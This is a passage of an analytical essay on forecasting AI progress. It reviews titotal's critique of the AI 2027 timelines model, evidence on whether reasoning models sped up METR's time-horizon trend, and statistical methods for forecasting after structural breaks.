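Nothing in the equations is specific to 2025, so titotal also ran them backward to compare them with the past. The formula multiplies the speed of algorithmic research by a fixed factor for each unit of progress. Running it backward divides the speed by that factor, so the speed eventually falls toward zero, which would mean that human researchers achieved almost nothing before they had AI.

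With Jurkovic's inputs, the formula implies that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. By titotal's calculation, the formula gives a speed of 1 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if the speed with a superhuman coder is 1.17, whereas Jurkovic expected 5.5.

The AI Futures Project traced the problem to a bug. Lifland had meant the fixed factor to apply only to AI's contribution, *v* − 1, leaving the human contribution constant:

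*v* = 1 + (*m*₀ − 1) × ((*m*₁ − 1)/(*m*₀ − 1))^(*p*/*P*)

With a starting speed of 1.1 and Lifland's final speed of 8.5, research halfway through the simulated work should run at 1.87 times the 2024 pace. The published code gave 3.06 because of a bug. Fixing it made the time-horizon model's median date nine months later.

After the fix, the superexponential runs matched METR's past horizons better, while the exponential runs fitted the earliest models worse. The group said the better match was largely luck, because nobody had run the model backward before publishing it, and that doing so would have exposed the bug. It still considers such tests weak evidence about the future, because METR's series is short and noisy and combines three sets of tasks. titotal asks only that a model pass them before anyone relies on it, and in this case a simple test revealed a substantial error. The AI Futures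 Model now starts its simulations in 2012 so that users can compare them with past data.

Together, the fix, the changes Peter Johnson had prompted and a few smaller changes moved the median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group regards changes of this size as normal in a young field. Both medians are within the model's original 80% interval of 2025 to 2039, but anyone who had planned around the first would have had to shift their plans by more than two years.

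### Data that never reached the simulation

titotal's finding that the benchmarks-and-gaps simulation never used the fitted RE-Bench curve led to a dispute about the write-up. The curve gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027, whereas the distribution that Jurkovic entered peaked in the second half of 2025.

titotal at first called the write-up's account a falsehood, believing that it had left out the forecasters' own dates. They were in a table in its RE-Bench section, and titotal retracted the charge and apologized. titotal still thought the write-up implied that the fitted curve fed the simulation. The AI Futures Project disagreed, noting that the two forecasters could not have had different dates if both had simply used the curve, but it clarified the text.

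The group mostly accepted titotal's more basic objection to this part of the model. METR had measured AI's current time horizon, but the simulation started at an unknown future date, so the forecasters had to guess the horizon and doubling time at that date. They also shortened the doubling time in runs that were supposed to be exponential. The group attributed this partly to a lack of time, and dropped RE-Bench from the AI Futures Model.

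titotal also objected to a graph on the AI 2027 website. Members of the group had compared new AI systems with its curve and presented the match as weak evidence for the forecast, but the curve didn't come from either simulation. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, while the simulations used 10%. The group apologized for not using a real run, and later found that a bug had kept the curve from following even the 15% rule. It added that the model's central path was lower in 2025, so the new systems would have looked like stronger evidence for short timelines. Even so, comparing new data with a curve tests a forecast only if the curve belongs to it.

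### Two curves through the same eleven points

titotal's most general argument doesn't depend on any of these mistakes. METR's chart had 11 models at the time, and titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the superexponential rule without AI's help with research. Its best fit had a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a first doubling of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%.

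The other, which titotal called "quadexp," also starts at 9.5 minutes. The horizon doubles at a rate of 2.17 times a year at first, and that rate rises by 0.2 every year. Growth accelerates on both curves, but quadexp never becomes infinite. These are the horizons that the fitted parameters give, in working time:

| Time relative to early 2025 | Superexponential rule | Quadexp |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
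| 2 years before | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Start | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 year after | 1.1 hours | 46 minutes |
| 2 years after | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 years after | 4 months | 27 hours |
| 4 years after | 800 years | 1.2 months |
| 4.6 years after | Infinite | 4 months |

The curves fit the 11 points about equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. They differ less in their arrival dates. Both curves are so steep that they reach Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months only about 16 months apart, and Lifland's threshold of ten years about two and a half years apart. A forecaster who knew that one of the two curves was right could still give a useful range.

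The range becomes much wider with other shapes. titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible story behind it:

| Story | AI reaches 1.5 months | AI reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential rule, with AI's help and Jurkovic's inputs | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster pace of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
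| Quadexp | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| The faster pace continues briefly, then progress stalls | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of them and didn't consider them equally likely. Some fit only if the forecaster has a reason to ignore the older models, and titotal chose the level at which progress stalls, ten hours, arbitrarily. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on the group's own blog.

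titotal and the AI Futures Project disagreed about how to forecast from so little data. titotal counted about nine parameters in the full time-horizon model and thought that so few data points called for a simpler one, as METR had concluded when it kept to an exponential. The AI Futures Project repeated its argument for making judgments explicit, because forecasters who leave AI's help with research out of a model have to adjust for it by intuition afterward. Both are partly right, since extra parameters don't make 11 data points more informative, and a simpler model leaves the forecaster just as uncertain about AI's help with research.

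### Planning without a date

titotal declined to offer an alternative model. It would also be shaky, titotal wrote, and a precise forecast would make people overconfident and leave them unprepared when events turned out stranger than they had imagined. titotal had no objection to rough models as an exercise, but had seen people base life decisions on AI 2027. The advice was to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty, and to avoid actions that would be disastrous if one's expectations were badly wrong.

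The AI Futures Project agrees with the advice, but argues that nobody can follow it without some idea of the probabilities. Lifland's example is law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career. Someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to enroll implicitly assumes that advanced AI is far away, and someone who avoids every such commitment assumes that it could be close. "Extreme uncertainty" is compatible with very different probabilities. If it meant an equal chance in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance during a three-year degree would be 0.3%. Giving even a little weight to the expectations of AI companies' staff would make that chance many times higher.

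The group therefore prefers a flawed model, adjusted by intuition, to intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to titotal, praises the critique and treats the superexponential curve as suspect, setting its probability to about zero, but still defends using imperfect models.

titotal's advice can also be made more exact. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, suggested that people who reject forecasts as a basis for decisions are really working with a whole set of probability distributions. They choose the action whose worst outcome across the set is least bad. The commenter thought a model was still worth building, because it can shrink the set. For someone who takes titotal's six stories seriously, a good plan would have to work tolerably well whether AI automates coding within a year or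 never does.

### How far the criticism extends

The interpolation bug, the mislabeled graph and the unused RE-Bench fit were faults in one project's work, and the AI Futures Project has corrected or removed them. They are a reason to check other simulations carefully, but they don't show that the method fails.

Every long forecast from so few points has the problem of choosing a curve, including the AI Futures Model, whose date still depends heavily on how much easier each doubling gets. Basing the forecast on coding uplift leaves the same problem, because the evidence for how fast uplift grows comes mainly from two surveys at one company. METR's straight line is simpler, but extending it for ten years assumes that α is zero, which the 11 points can't establish either. Farmer and Lafond's method handles the problem better because its ranges reflect past errors, including those caused by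 breaks, but its user still has to judge whether AI resembles the technologies they studied.

Short forecasts depend much less on the choice of curve. One year after the start, titotal's two fitted curves differ by a factor of about 1.4, which is less than METR's measurement error for many individual models. So the data can support a forecast for the next year or so, even though they can't determine the shape of the curve.

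The same reasoning counts against confidence in a late date. Someone who is sure that AI won't automate coding before 2040 is also assuming a curve, perhaps one that levels off, and the 11 points also fit other curves. titotal is confident that AI won't set off runaway progress by improving its own software, but gives no evidence for this in the critique, and this belief is also an assumption about the curve's future shape. The AI Futures Project's most modest claim, that people shouldn't be confident that such AI is far away, is therefore compatible with most of titotal's argument.

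More data should narrow the range of forecast dates, though not necessarily soon. The AI Futures Project told a reader that the results from 2026 should on average narrow the range for an Automated Coder but could easily widen it. If progress looked slower than expected, more of the probability would move into later years, when computing power and research staff will probably be growing more slowly, and the dates would spread out.

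## Whether reasoning models changed the trend

Companies began releasing reasoning models in September 2024, and several measures of AI ability have risen faster since about that year. This is the clearest known case of a new training method changing the data that forecasters use. A simulation that treats every year since 2019 alike will predict milestones too late if the faster pace is permanent, while one that draws only on recent years will predict them too early if reasoning models gave progress only a temporary boost.

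### The steeper slope since 2024

METR's seven-month doubling time averages over a period in which the pace seems to have changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives separate doubling times for recent models, both on the original 170 tasks and on an expanded set of 228:

| Models included | Original tasks | Expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
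| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The trend is faster when measured from a later starting year, but the size of the difference depends on the tasks. When METR expanded its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper although the models hadn't changed. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 129 to 211 days on the original tasks, which includes the long-run figure of 196 days, but 107 to 161 days on the expanded set, which is entirely below it.

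It isn't clear when the change happened either. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which suggests the larger change came in 2025. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* reports that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, about half a year before the public could use o1-preview. If that date is right, public reasoning models can't have caused the acceleration, though companies may already have been using more reinforcement learning to train models to program. The true break may also have come later than the fitted one, since a few models can move the fitted date by months.

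### Eight curves tested on later models

An analyst who can choose the starting point can nearly always find a steeper line through the latest data. In April 2026, Epoch AI used a stricter test, comparing curves by how well they would have forecast models released later.

It tested four measures of ability. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line if the doubling time is constant. Epoch AI built the third from mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and mock versions of an American competition exam, and the fourth from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The analysis fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, *y* is the score, *t* is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters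 are fitted constants.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break between them | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
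| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ, with *p* above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*eᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

Epoch AI fitted all eight curves to the models released up to January 2024 and used them to predict the time horizons of later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until no models were left. Its main score was the typical error on models released within six months of the end of the fitted data.

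Companies have also been releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared each data set in four ways, including one that filled in a score for every day between releases. The main conclusions held in all four.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts on the capabilities index, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their line was two to three times as steep. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best.

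This result is stronger evidence than a good fit to past data, but the winning curve benefited from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to separate reasoning models from other models. The result supports the split as a description of what happened, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could have used the split to predict the change.

Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split. Epoch AI checked how stable the ranking was by leaving out one observation, or one block of days, at a time. A curve counted as close to the best if it beat the top-ranked model in at least 5% of these trials. Enough curves met this threshold that Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

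A curve with a constant doubling rate and one with a rising rate barely differ over six months, like titotal's two fitted curves. Suppose the rate has risen from 1.7 to 3.4 doublings a year over two years. One curve holds it at 3.4, and the other keeps raising it by 0.85 a year. After six months the two horizons differ by about 8%, far less than METR's error on a single model. After three years they differ by a factor of about 14.

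The test also couldn't have found a gradual leveling-off. Six of the eight curves must either stay straight or bend upward, and only the other two, which use separate lines, could have shown a slower recent pace. Epoch AI was looking for acceleration, and its result is compatible with a faster pace that is about to end.

### Outside coding and mathematics

The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, the main targets of reinforcement learning. In WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, which would explain why progress on WeirdML continued at a steady rate. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend.

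METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends in several other domains, though the horizons differed widely. Its November 2026 tests included work that is hard to score automatically. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that AI is weaker at judgment than at coding, but they come from a single date, so they can't show how fast its judgment is improving.

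OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which draws on the company's records of its own work, estimates that AI agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the length of task they could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

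Naam uses OpenAI's data to argue the opposite. He estimates that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes 80% of the time, and finds that this task length grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. Both conclusions can be true if agents have improved more on long, difficult jobs than at avoiding occasional failures on short ones. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. None of these records predates reasoning models, so they can't show whether the pace of real work changed in 2024.

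### Base ability times reasoning

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) accept that reasoning models sped up progress but argue that the recent pace may be a poor guide to the future. New technologies often improve very quickly at first and then level off, and reasoning may follow the same pattern.

One analysis first fitted a single S-shaped curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its inflection point, where growth in minutes per year is fastest, fell on June 6, 2025. METR had considered such a curve and found an inflection far in the future.

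They then split ability into two parts:

*h* = γ₁ × *b*(*d*) × (1 + γ₂ × *r*(*d*))

Here *h* is the time horizon of a model released on date *d*. The base ability *b* comes from pretraining and other ordinary training, and *r* is the quality of the model's reasoning, which counts as zero if the model doesn't reason at length. Both *b* and *r* follow their own S-curves, and the constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The two parts multiply because reasoning needs a strong base model. In the fitted version, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

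Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which ability is the product of several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. At first every curve grows exponentially, so the product does too. As the curves level off one after another, the product grows at a lower and lower percentage rate, and it stops growing after the last inflection.

The theorem shows how growth driven by several technologies can last a long time and still end. It doesn't explain the speed-up in 2024, because in the simplified version the percentage growth rate can only fall. The fitted equation allows a speed-up because it adds reasoning to a base that already works without it.

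The evidence for the S-curves is weak. Ge and colleagues measured how well each curve fitted the same 15 AI models they had used to draw it, and the S-curves have more adjustable parameters than METR's exponential. The average squared error was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because they fitted the three in different ways.

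The fit depends heavily on the units used to measure errors. METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. The single S-curve minimizes errors in minutes, where a factor of two is about two seconds for GPT-2 and over two hours for GPT-5. Being wrong about GPT-2 by a factor of a thousand would add little to the total error, so the curve's shape depends almost entirely on the handful of models from 2024 and 2025.

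Another reason METR rejects S-curve fits is that, while growth still looks exponential, tiny differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings. The disagreement over the inflection date is an example of this. Ge and colleagues say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to replace it with a rigorous one of their own.

### The slowdown that was due in 2026

The single S-curve implies a ceiling of around 200 minutes. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection, here June 2025, and METR's estimates on either side of that date were 94 minutes for o3 and 109 for Grok 4. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks was 289 minutes, above that ceiling. Anthropic released that model in November 2025, before the paper appeared, but it wasn't among the 15 models.

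The single measurement for Opus 4.5 could be a fluke, and its wide interval included values below the ceiling. METR put the next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval as 5 to 66 hours, which is entirely above the ceiling.

The two-part model allowed for more growth. It follows METR's trend of doubling every seven months until July 2026, when the horizon reaches around five hours. Growth in reasoning passes its inflection point in June, after which it can less than double the horizon. The same limit applies to base ability, and most of its growth should already be over. The model's ceiling is therefore below about 20 hours and probably nearer ten. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on harder tasks, and a doubling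 time of about 3.6 months.

The predicted plateau had not appeared by then. A doubling time averages over many releases, so a slowdown of a few months would barely show in it, and the change of tasks makes the 27 hours hard to compare with earlier figures. Even so, the fitted ceilings were too low. The boost could still fade, but at a later date or a higher ceiling.

*METR Time Horizons* makes that case without fitting an S-curve. It attributes the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 to companies using a rapidly rising share of their computation for reinforcement learning. Once that share is large, the computation used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computation. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, with time horizons again doubling every seven months. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as two years of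 doubling every seven months.

A reader of that post suggested that the 80% horizon seemed to jump with the first reasoning models and had already returned to its old slope after o3. Later data don't fit this well. Estimated from its 50% horizon using the usual ratio, o3's 80% horizon was roughly 20 to 30 minutes in April 2025. Naam gives an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which came out about a year later. That is at least three doublings, compared with fewer than two on the old slope.

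Continued growth doesn't prove that reasoning is still improving as fast as before. The growth may now come from another source, such as AI's own help with research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent speed-up at that company to such help. Ge and colleagues predicted the plateau only if there were no further breakthroughs. Unless forecasters say in advance what would count as a breakthrough, they can explain any continued growth by saying that one must have occurred.

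### Small steps that add up to a straight line

Reasoning models may also have been less of a break than they seemed. A new method usually starts out crude and only slightly helpful, and researchers improve it over months or years. OpenAI reportedly had a prototype of its reasoning method by November 2023, ten months before o1-preview. Companies also try new methods on small models first and do their largest training runs only occasionally, so a release can combine many small advances and look like a jump.

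Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might lead to eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He estimated that progress in 2025 was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but he saw no very large jumps despite much larger training runs.

A series of S-curves can produce a steady exponential if new ones keep starting. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by ten over two years and then stops helping, just as the next one begins. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, so the horizon doubles every seven months on average, as in METR's long-run trend. Someone who looked closely at any one method would see its gains running out and expect progress to stall.

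On this view, the long-run average is a better guide than the latest slope, provided that new methods keep arriving at about the same rate. It is less clear whether reasoning was an ordinary step or an unusually large one. Epoch AI's results suggest it was unusually large, at least in coding and mathematics. But its capabilities index begins in 2022, and its time-horizon test had data on only a few early models, so there is little data on how large ordinary steps were.

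### How each reading changes a simulation

A forecast starting from Claude Opus 4.5 shows how much the choice matters. The model's horizon on the expanded tasks was 320 minutes, about five doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. The dates below count from November 2025 and leave out noise and any feedback from AI research.

| Reading | Doubling time | Horizon in November 2026 | One-month horizon |
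|---|---|---|---|
| One trend since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| Faster trend since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| Faster trend since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | February 2027 |

A simulation that assumes a single trend estimates the doubling time from the whole history and treats the fast growth since 2024 as chance. This estimate uses the most data, but it will be wrong for as long as the faster pace lasts.

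A forecaster who thinks the trend broke uses only the models released after the break. That leaves fewer points, so the interval for the doubling time should be wider, and the starting year is another uncertain input. Moving the starting year from 2023 to 2024 brings the milestone forward by seven months. The simulation can also draw the break date at random, which spreads the forecast over both rows. If reasoning models caused only a one-off jump, the forecaster should start from the higher level and use the old slope.

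If progress needs further breakthroughs, the simulation has to sample when they arrive and how much each one helps. Suppose current methods have run out, and reaching a one-month horizon takes two new ones, which arrive at random about once every two years. The median wait for the second is then 3.4 years, and the 80% interval runs from about one year to nearly eight. Even if each method took full effect immediately, the median date for the milestone would be April 2029, with an 80% interval from December 2026 to September 2033. The two-year figure has to come from a judgment about which of the few candidate past advances were comparable, because no trend line determines it.

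Forecasters often compromise between the long-run and recent trends. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calculated in early 2026 that the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. It raised the median forecast to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster, and put the 20th percentile at 15 hours and the 80th at 40. About a month later, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had reached half the median forecast.

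METR measured 27 hours in November, which falls between the first two rows of the table, but its reported doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) falls between the last two. The switch to harder tasks may explain the mismatch, so the slope on one consistent set of tasks is the better guide for choosing between these readings.

### Evidence that could separate the readings

A year of new data on a single model is limited evidence of whether the trend changed. Horizons that double every 3.5 months grow about 3.3 times as much in a year as horizons that double every seven, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 covered a factor of 13. Measurements of many models on the same tasks would help, because the errors they share hardly affect the slope.

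Tasks that reinforcement learning doesn't target would be more informative. If progress on those tasks also sped up in 2024, either reasoning is a general ability or something other than reinforcement learning caused the speedup. If progress on them stayed on its old trend, as it did on WeirdML, a forecaster should use the faster trend only for milestones that consist mostly of checkable work. METR's new judgment tasks could help settle this once METR has scores from several generations of models, some of which it could get by running older models on the tasks.

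Developers or outside evaluators could also use the equation that Ge and colleagues proposed to run another test, comparing the same model's time horizons with reasoning switched on and off. Dividing the horizon with reasoning by the horizon without it estimates 1 + γ₂*r*, the contribution of reasoning, without curve fitting. If this ratio stopped rising across successive models while the horizon kept growing at the same pace, something other than reasoning would have to be driving the growth. The comparison is imperfect because a model trained to reason may do badly when it can't, and reinforcement learning also improves skills that remain when reasoning is off.

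Data on reinforcement learning spending would help test the idea that reasoning models gave progress a temporary boost. If the boost came from rapidly increasing that spending, progress should slow when spending growth slows, even if total computation keeps growing at its usual rate. Companies rarely publish the figures, so outsiders have to infer the cause from changes in the rate of progress, often months after they happen.

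## How a forecast degrades after a break, and what can limit the damage

When the pace of progress changes, the error in a forecast based on the old pace starts small and grows every month. For about a year it is no larger than ordinary noise. A worked example shows how fast the error grows. Its inputs are illustrative, though the two doubling times match METR's figure for the years since 2019 and its possible figure for 2024.

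### A seven-month trend that becomes a four-month trend

Suppose the time horizon has been doubling every seven months, and on the day of the forecast it starts doubling every four months without the forecaster knowing. The old pace is 1/7 ≈ 0.143 doublings a month and the new one is 1/4 = 0.25, so the forecast falls behind by 0.107 doublings a month. After one year it is 1.3 doublings too low, and the true horizon is 2.4 times the forecast. After two years it is 2.6 doublings too low, a factor of 6.

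A wide enough interval might still contain the outcome, and how often it does depends on the size of the noise. This example sets the noise at 0.3 doublings a month, or about one doubling over a year (0.3 × √12), which is close to what the ratio of noise to drift in Farmer and Lafond's data would imply for AI. The forecaster knows the size of the monthly noise, σ, and has *m* = 48 monthly changes from the old process. For a forecast τ months ahead, the forecaster uses Farmer and Lafond's error variance, σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

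For a forecast two years ahead, the variance is 0.09 × (24 + 576/48) = 3.24, so the standard deviation is 1.8 doublings. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard deviations, or 2.31 doublings, either side of the forecast. But the break has moved the center of the possible outcomes to 2.57 doublings above the forecast, which is 0.15 standard deviations above the upper end of the interval. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, about 44% of them fall within the interval, since almost none fall below its lower end.

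| Months ahead | Forecast too low by (doublings) | Standard deviation | 80% interval, either side | Outcomes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 56% |
| 24 | 2.57 | 1.80 | 2.31 | 44% |
| 36 | 3.86 | 2.38 | 3.05 | 37% |

If the past data had been half as noisy, the interval would have been half as wide and would have covered even fewer outcomes, only 18% after one year.

A longer history also makes it worse. While a process stays the same, more data improve the forecast, as Farmer and Lafond found. In the variance formula, a larger *m* shrinks the term τ²/*m*, which represents doubt about the slope. After a break, that only narrows the interval around the wrong slope:

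| Months of data from the old process | Covered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 60% | 51% | 47% |
| 48 | 56% | 44% | 37% |
| 96 | 54% | 39% | 29% |
| Unlimited | 51% | 32% | 19% |

The forecaster with two years of data does best, but only by accident. The interval is wide because the slope is hard to estimate from 24 changes, and the extra width leaves some room for a break that the forecaster never considered.

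### Breaks as the main cause of failed forecasts

Economists have studied this problem for decades because economies change abruptly and forecasts often fail when they do. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) summarizes research by Michael Clements and David Hendry that attributes most forecast failures to structural breaks rather than badly specified models. A model that leaves out relevant variables fits the past less closely, but its forecasts are about as accurate as that fit suggests as long as the process stays the same. If average growth shifts from γ to γ*, however, even a model that described the past perfectly will be wrong about the next period's growth by γ* − γ on average until the forecaster revises the estimate of average growth.

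A more detailed model of AI progress therefore helps after a break only if the break changes one of the model's inputs and the forecaster notices the change.

A break that only raises the level is easier to handle than one that changes the slope. A one-time jump causes no lasting error in a random-walk forecast, whereas a fitted line keeps predicting a return to the old level. Castle and colleagues find the same fault in a large class of economic models, which keep forecasting a return to the old equilibrium after it has moved.

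Forecasting methods also differ in how long a jump affects their forecasts. *SynForecast* (2026) compares three methods on simulated monthly series, with and without a single large jump. A method that fits the whole history lost a little accuracy whenever the jump was at least six months old. A neural network that used only the last 18 months of data did badly when the jump fell within that window but was almost unaffected by earlier jumps, so a short window helps only once the jump is outside it.

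Real intervals for distant dates do tend to be too narrow. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested six models on 136 economic series, each covering about 150 years. They forecast averages over the next 10, 25 and 50 years and counted how often the outcome fell within a nominal 68% interval. One of the models treats each year's growth as an independent draw around a fixed average, which amounts to a random walk with drift. These are the median results for variables such as economic growth and inflation:

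| How the model treats growth rates | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average, independent years | 50% | 42% | 27% |
| Above-average years tend to follow each other | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| Growth rate itself wanders without limit | 95% | 98% | 100% |

Breaks may explain only part of the shortfall in the first row, since runs of good or bad years also make such intervals too narrow. The second model allows for those runs, and its intervals were typically only 1.4 to 1.6 times as wide as the first model's. A forecaster can also easily overcorrect. The third model's intervals were about 7 times as wide as the first model's at 10 years and 24 times as wide at 50, so they nearly always contained the outcome but were too wide to be much use for planning.

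### How much old data to keep

Once some data from the new process have arrived, the forecaster must decide how much of the older data to use. An estimate from only the new data is centered on the right slope but very noisy. Older data reduce the noise but pull the estimate toward the old slope. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) proved that discarding everything from before the break, which is the usual advice, is often a mistake. Keeping more of the old data is worthwhile when the break is small, when few new data exist, and when the series has become noisier since the break.

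Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, give an exact formula for the model in the example, a random walk whose drift changes once. Suppose the forecaster averages the last *W* monthly changes, of which *n* came after the break. The expected squared error in the estimated slope, in units of σ², is:

(λ × (*W* − *n*)/*W*)² + 1/*W*

Here λ is the size of the break divided by the monthly noise, or 0.107/0.3 ≈ 0.36 in the example. The first part is the squared bias, which is zero if every month in the window came after the break. The second part is the variance, which falls as the window gets longer.

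The next table applies this to a forecaster who, one year after the break, has 12 months of new data and 48 months of old data and wants to forecast two years ahead.

| Months used | Of which before the break | Squared bias | Variance | Typical forecast error (doublings) | 80% interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 18 | 6 | 0.014 | 0.056 | 2.4 | 77% |
| 36 | 24 | 0.057 | 0.028 | 2.6 | 63% |
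| 60 | 48 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 2.7 | 53% |

In this example, the best window is about 18 months, but the choice hardly affects accuracy. Even a forecaster who knew the new slope exactly would typically be wrong by 1.5 doublings because of future noise. The main benefit of a short window is better coverage. With 12 months of data, the interval runs from about a tenth of the forecast to ten times the forecast, and it contains the outcome as often as it should. With all 60 months, the interval extends by a factor of less than five either way and misses the outcome nearly half the time.

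Discarding old data right after the break makes the forecast much worse. According to the formula, keeping the entire record is better for the first four months. Even a forecaster who learned of the break on the day it happened could not yet estimate the new slope well enough to forecast better with it than with the old slope.

To choose the best window, the forecaster must know when the break happened and how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann tested several methods on thousands of simulated series. A method that estimated the ideal window from the data generally did slightly worse than discarding the old data, because its estimates of the break were poor. In series of 100 observations with a large break after the 75th, a standard test placed the break at the 62nd on average. Methods that didn't try to date the break did better when the break was small.

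The oldest data become less relevant with each break that speeds up progress, but they become relevant again if the old pace returns. A forecaster who thinks reasoning models sped up progress only temporarily therefore has a reason to keep the data from before 2024.

### Averaging over windows and models

A forecaster who can't choose a window can average the results from several, which requires no knowledge of the break. In the example, averaging the slopes from windows of 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 months gives a squared error of 0.063, compared with 0.070 for the best single window. The 12-month window happens to start at the break, but windows of 6, 18, 30, 42 and 54 months do equally well. The recent months are in every window, so they count the most, and older months count gradually less.

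Pesaran and Pick found the same over a wide range of cases. With 100 observations and a break slightly larger than the one in the example, averaging reduced the squared forecast error by 2% to 6% of the noise variance, compared with using all the data. When there was no break, averaging raised the error by about 1%. It also beat estimating the break date and discarding the earlier data, except when the break was as large as the noise. In a test on the weekly returns of 20 stock-index futures, averaging had the lowest error overall, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

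Averaging improves the central forecast more than the interval. If the forecaster accounts only for the noise in the averaged slope, the 80% interval in the example covers 68% of outcomes. A simulation can improve the interval by choosing a window at random for each run. The interval then also reflects the differences between the windows' slopes, which are largest after a break.

Forecasters can also average over different models, which helps if a break pushes the models' errors in different directions or affects some models less than others. Sarma and colleagues suggest comparing trends in computing power, benchmark scores and task length, and being more confident when they agree. But a single new training method can make progress faster than the trends in both benchmark scores and task length predict. A forecast based on computing power might also be too low if the new method used computation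 more efficiently. Averaging the models would not reduce this shared error, though it would still reduce the effect of their separate errors.

Castle and colleagues compare all such remedies to insurance, because the forecaster accepts somewhat larger errors in ordinary times in exchange for smaller ones after a break. How much extra error is worth accepting depends on how often breaks happen and how large they are.

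### Simulating breaks that haven't happened yet

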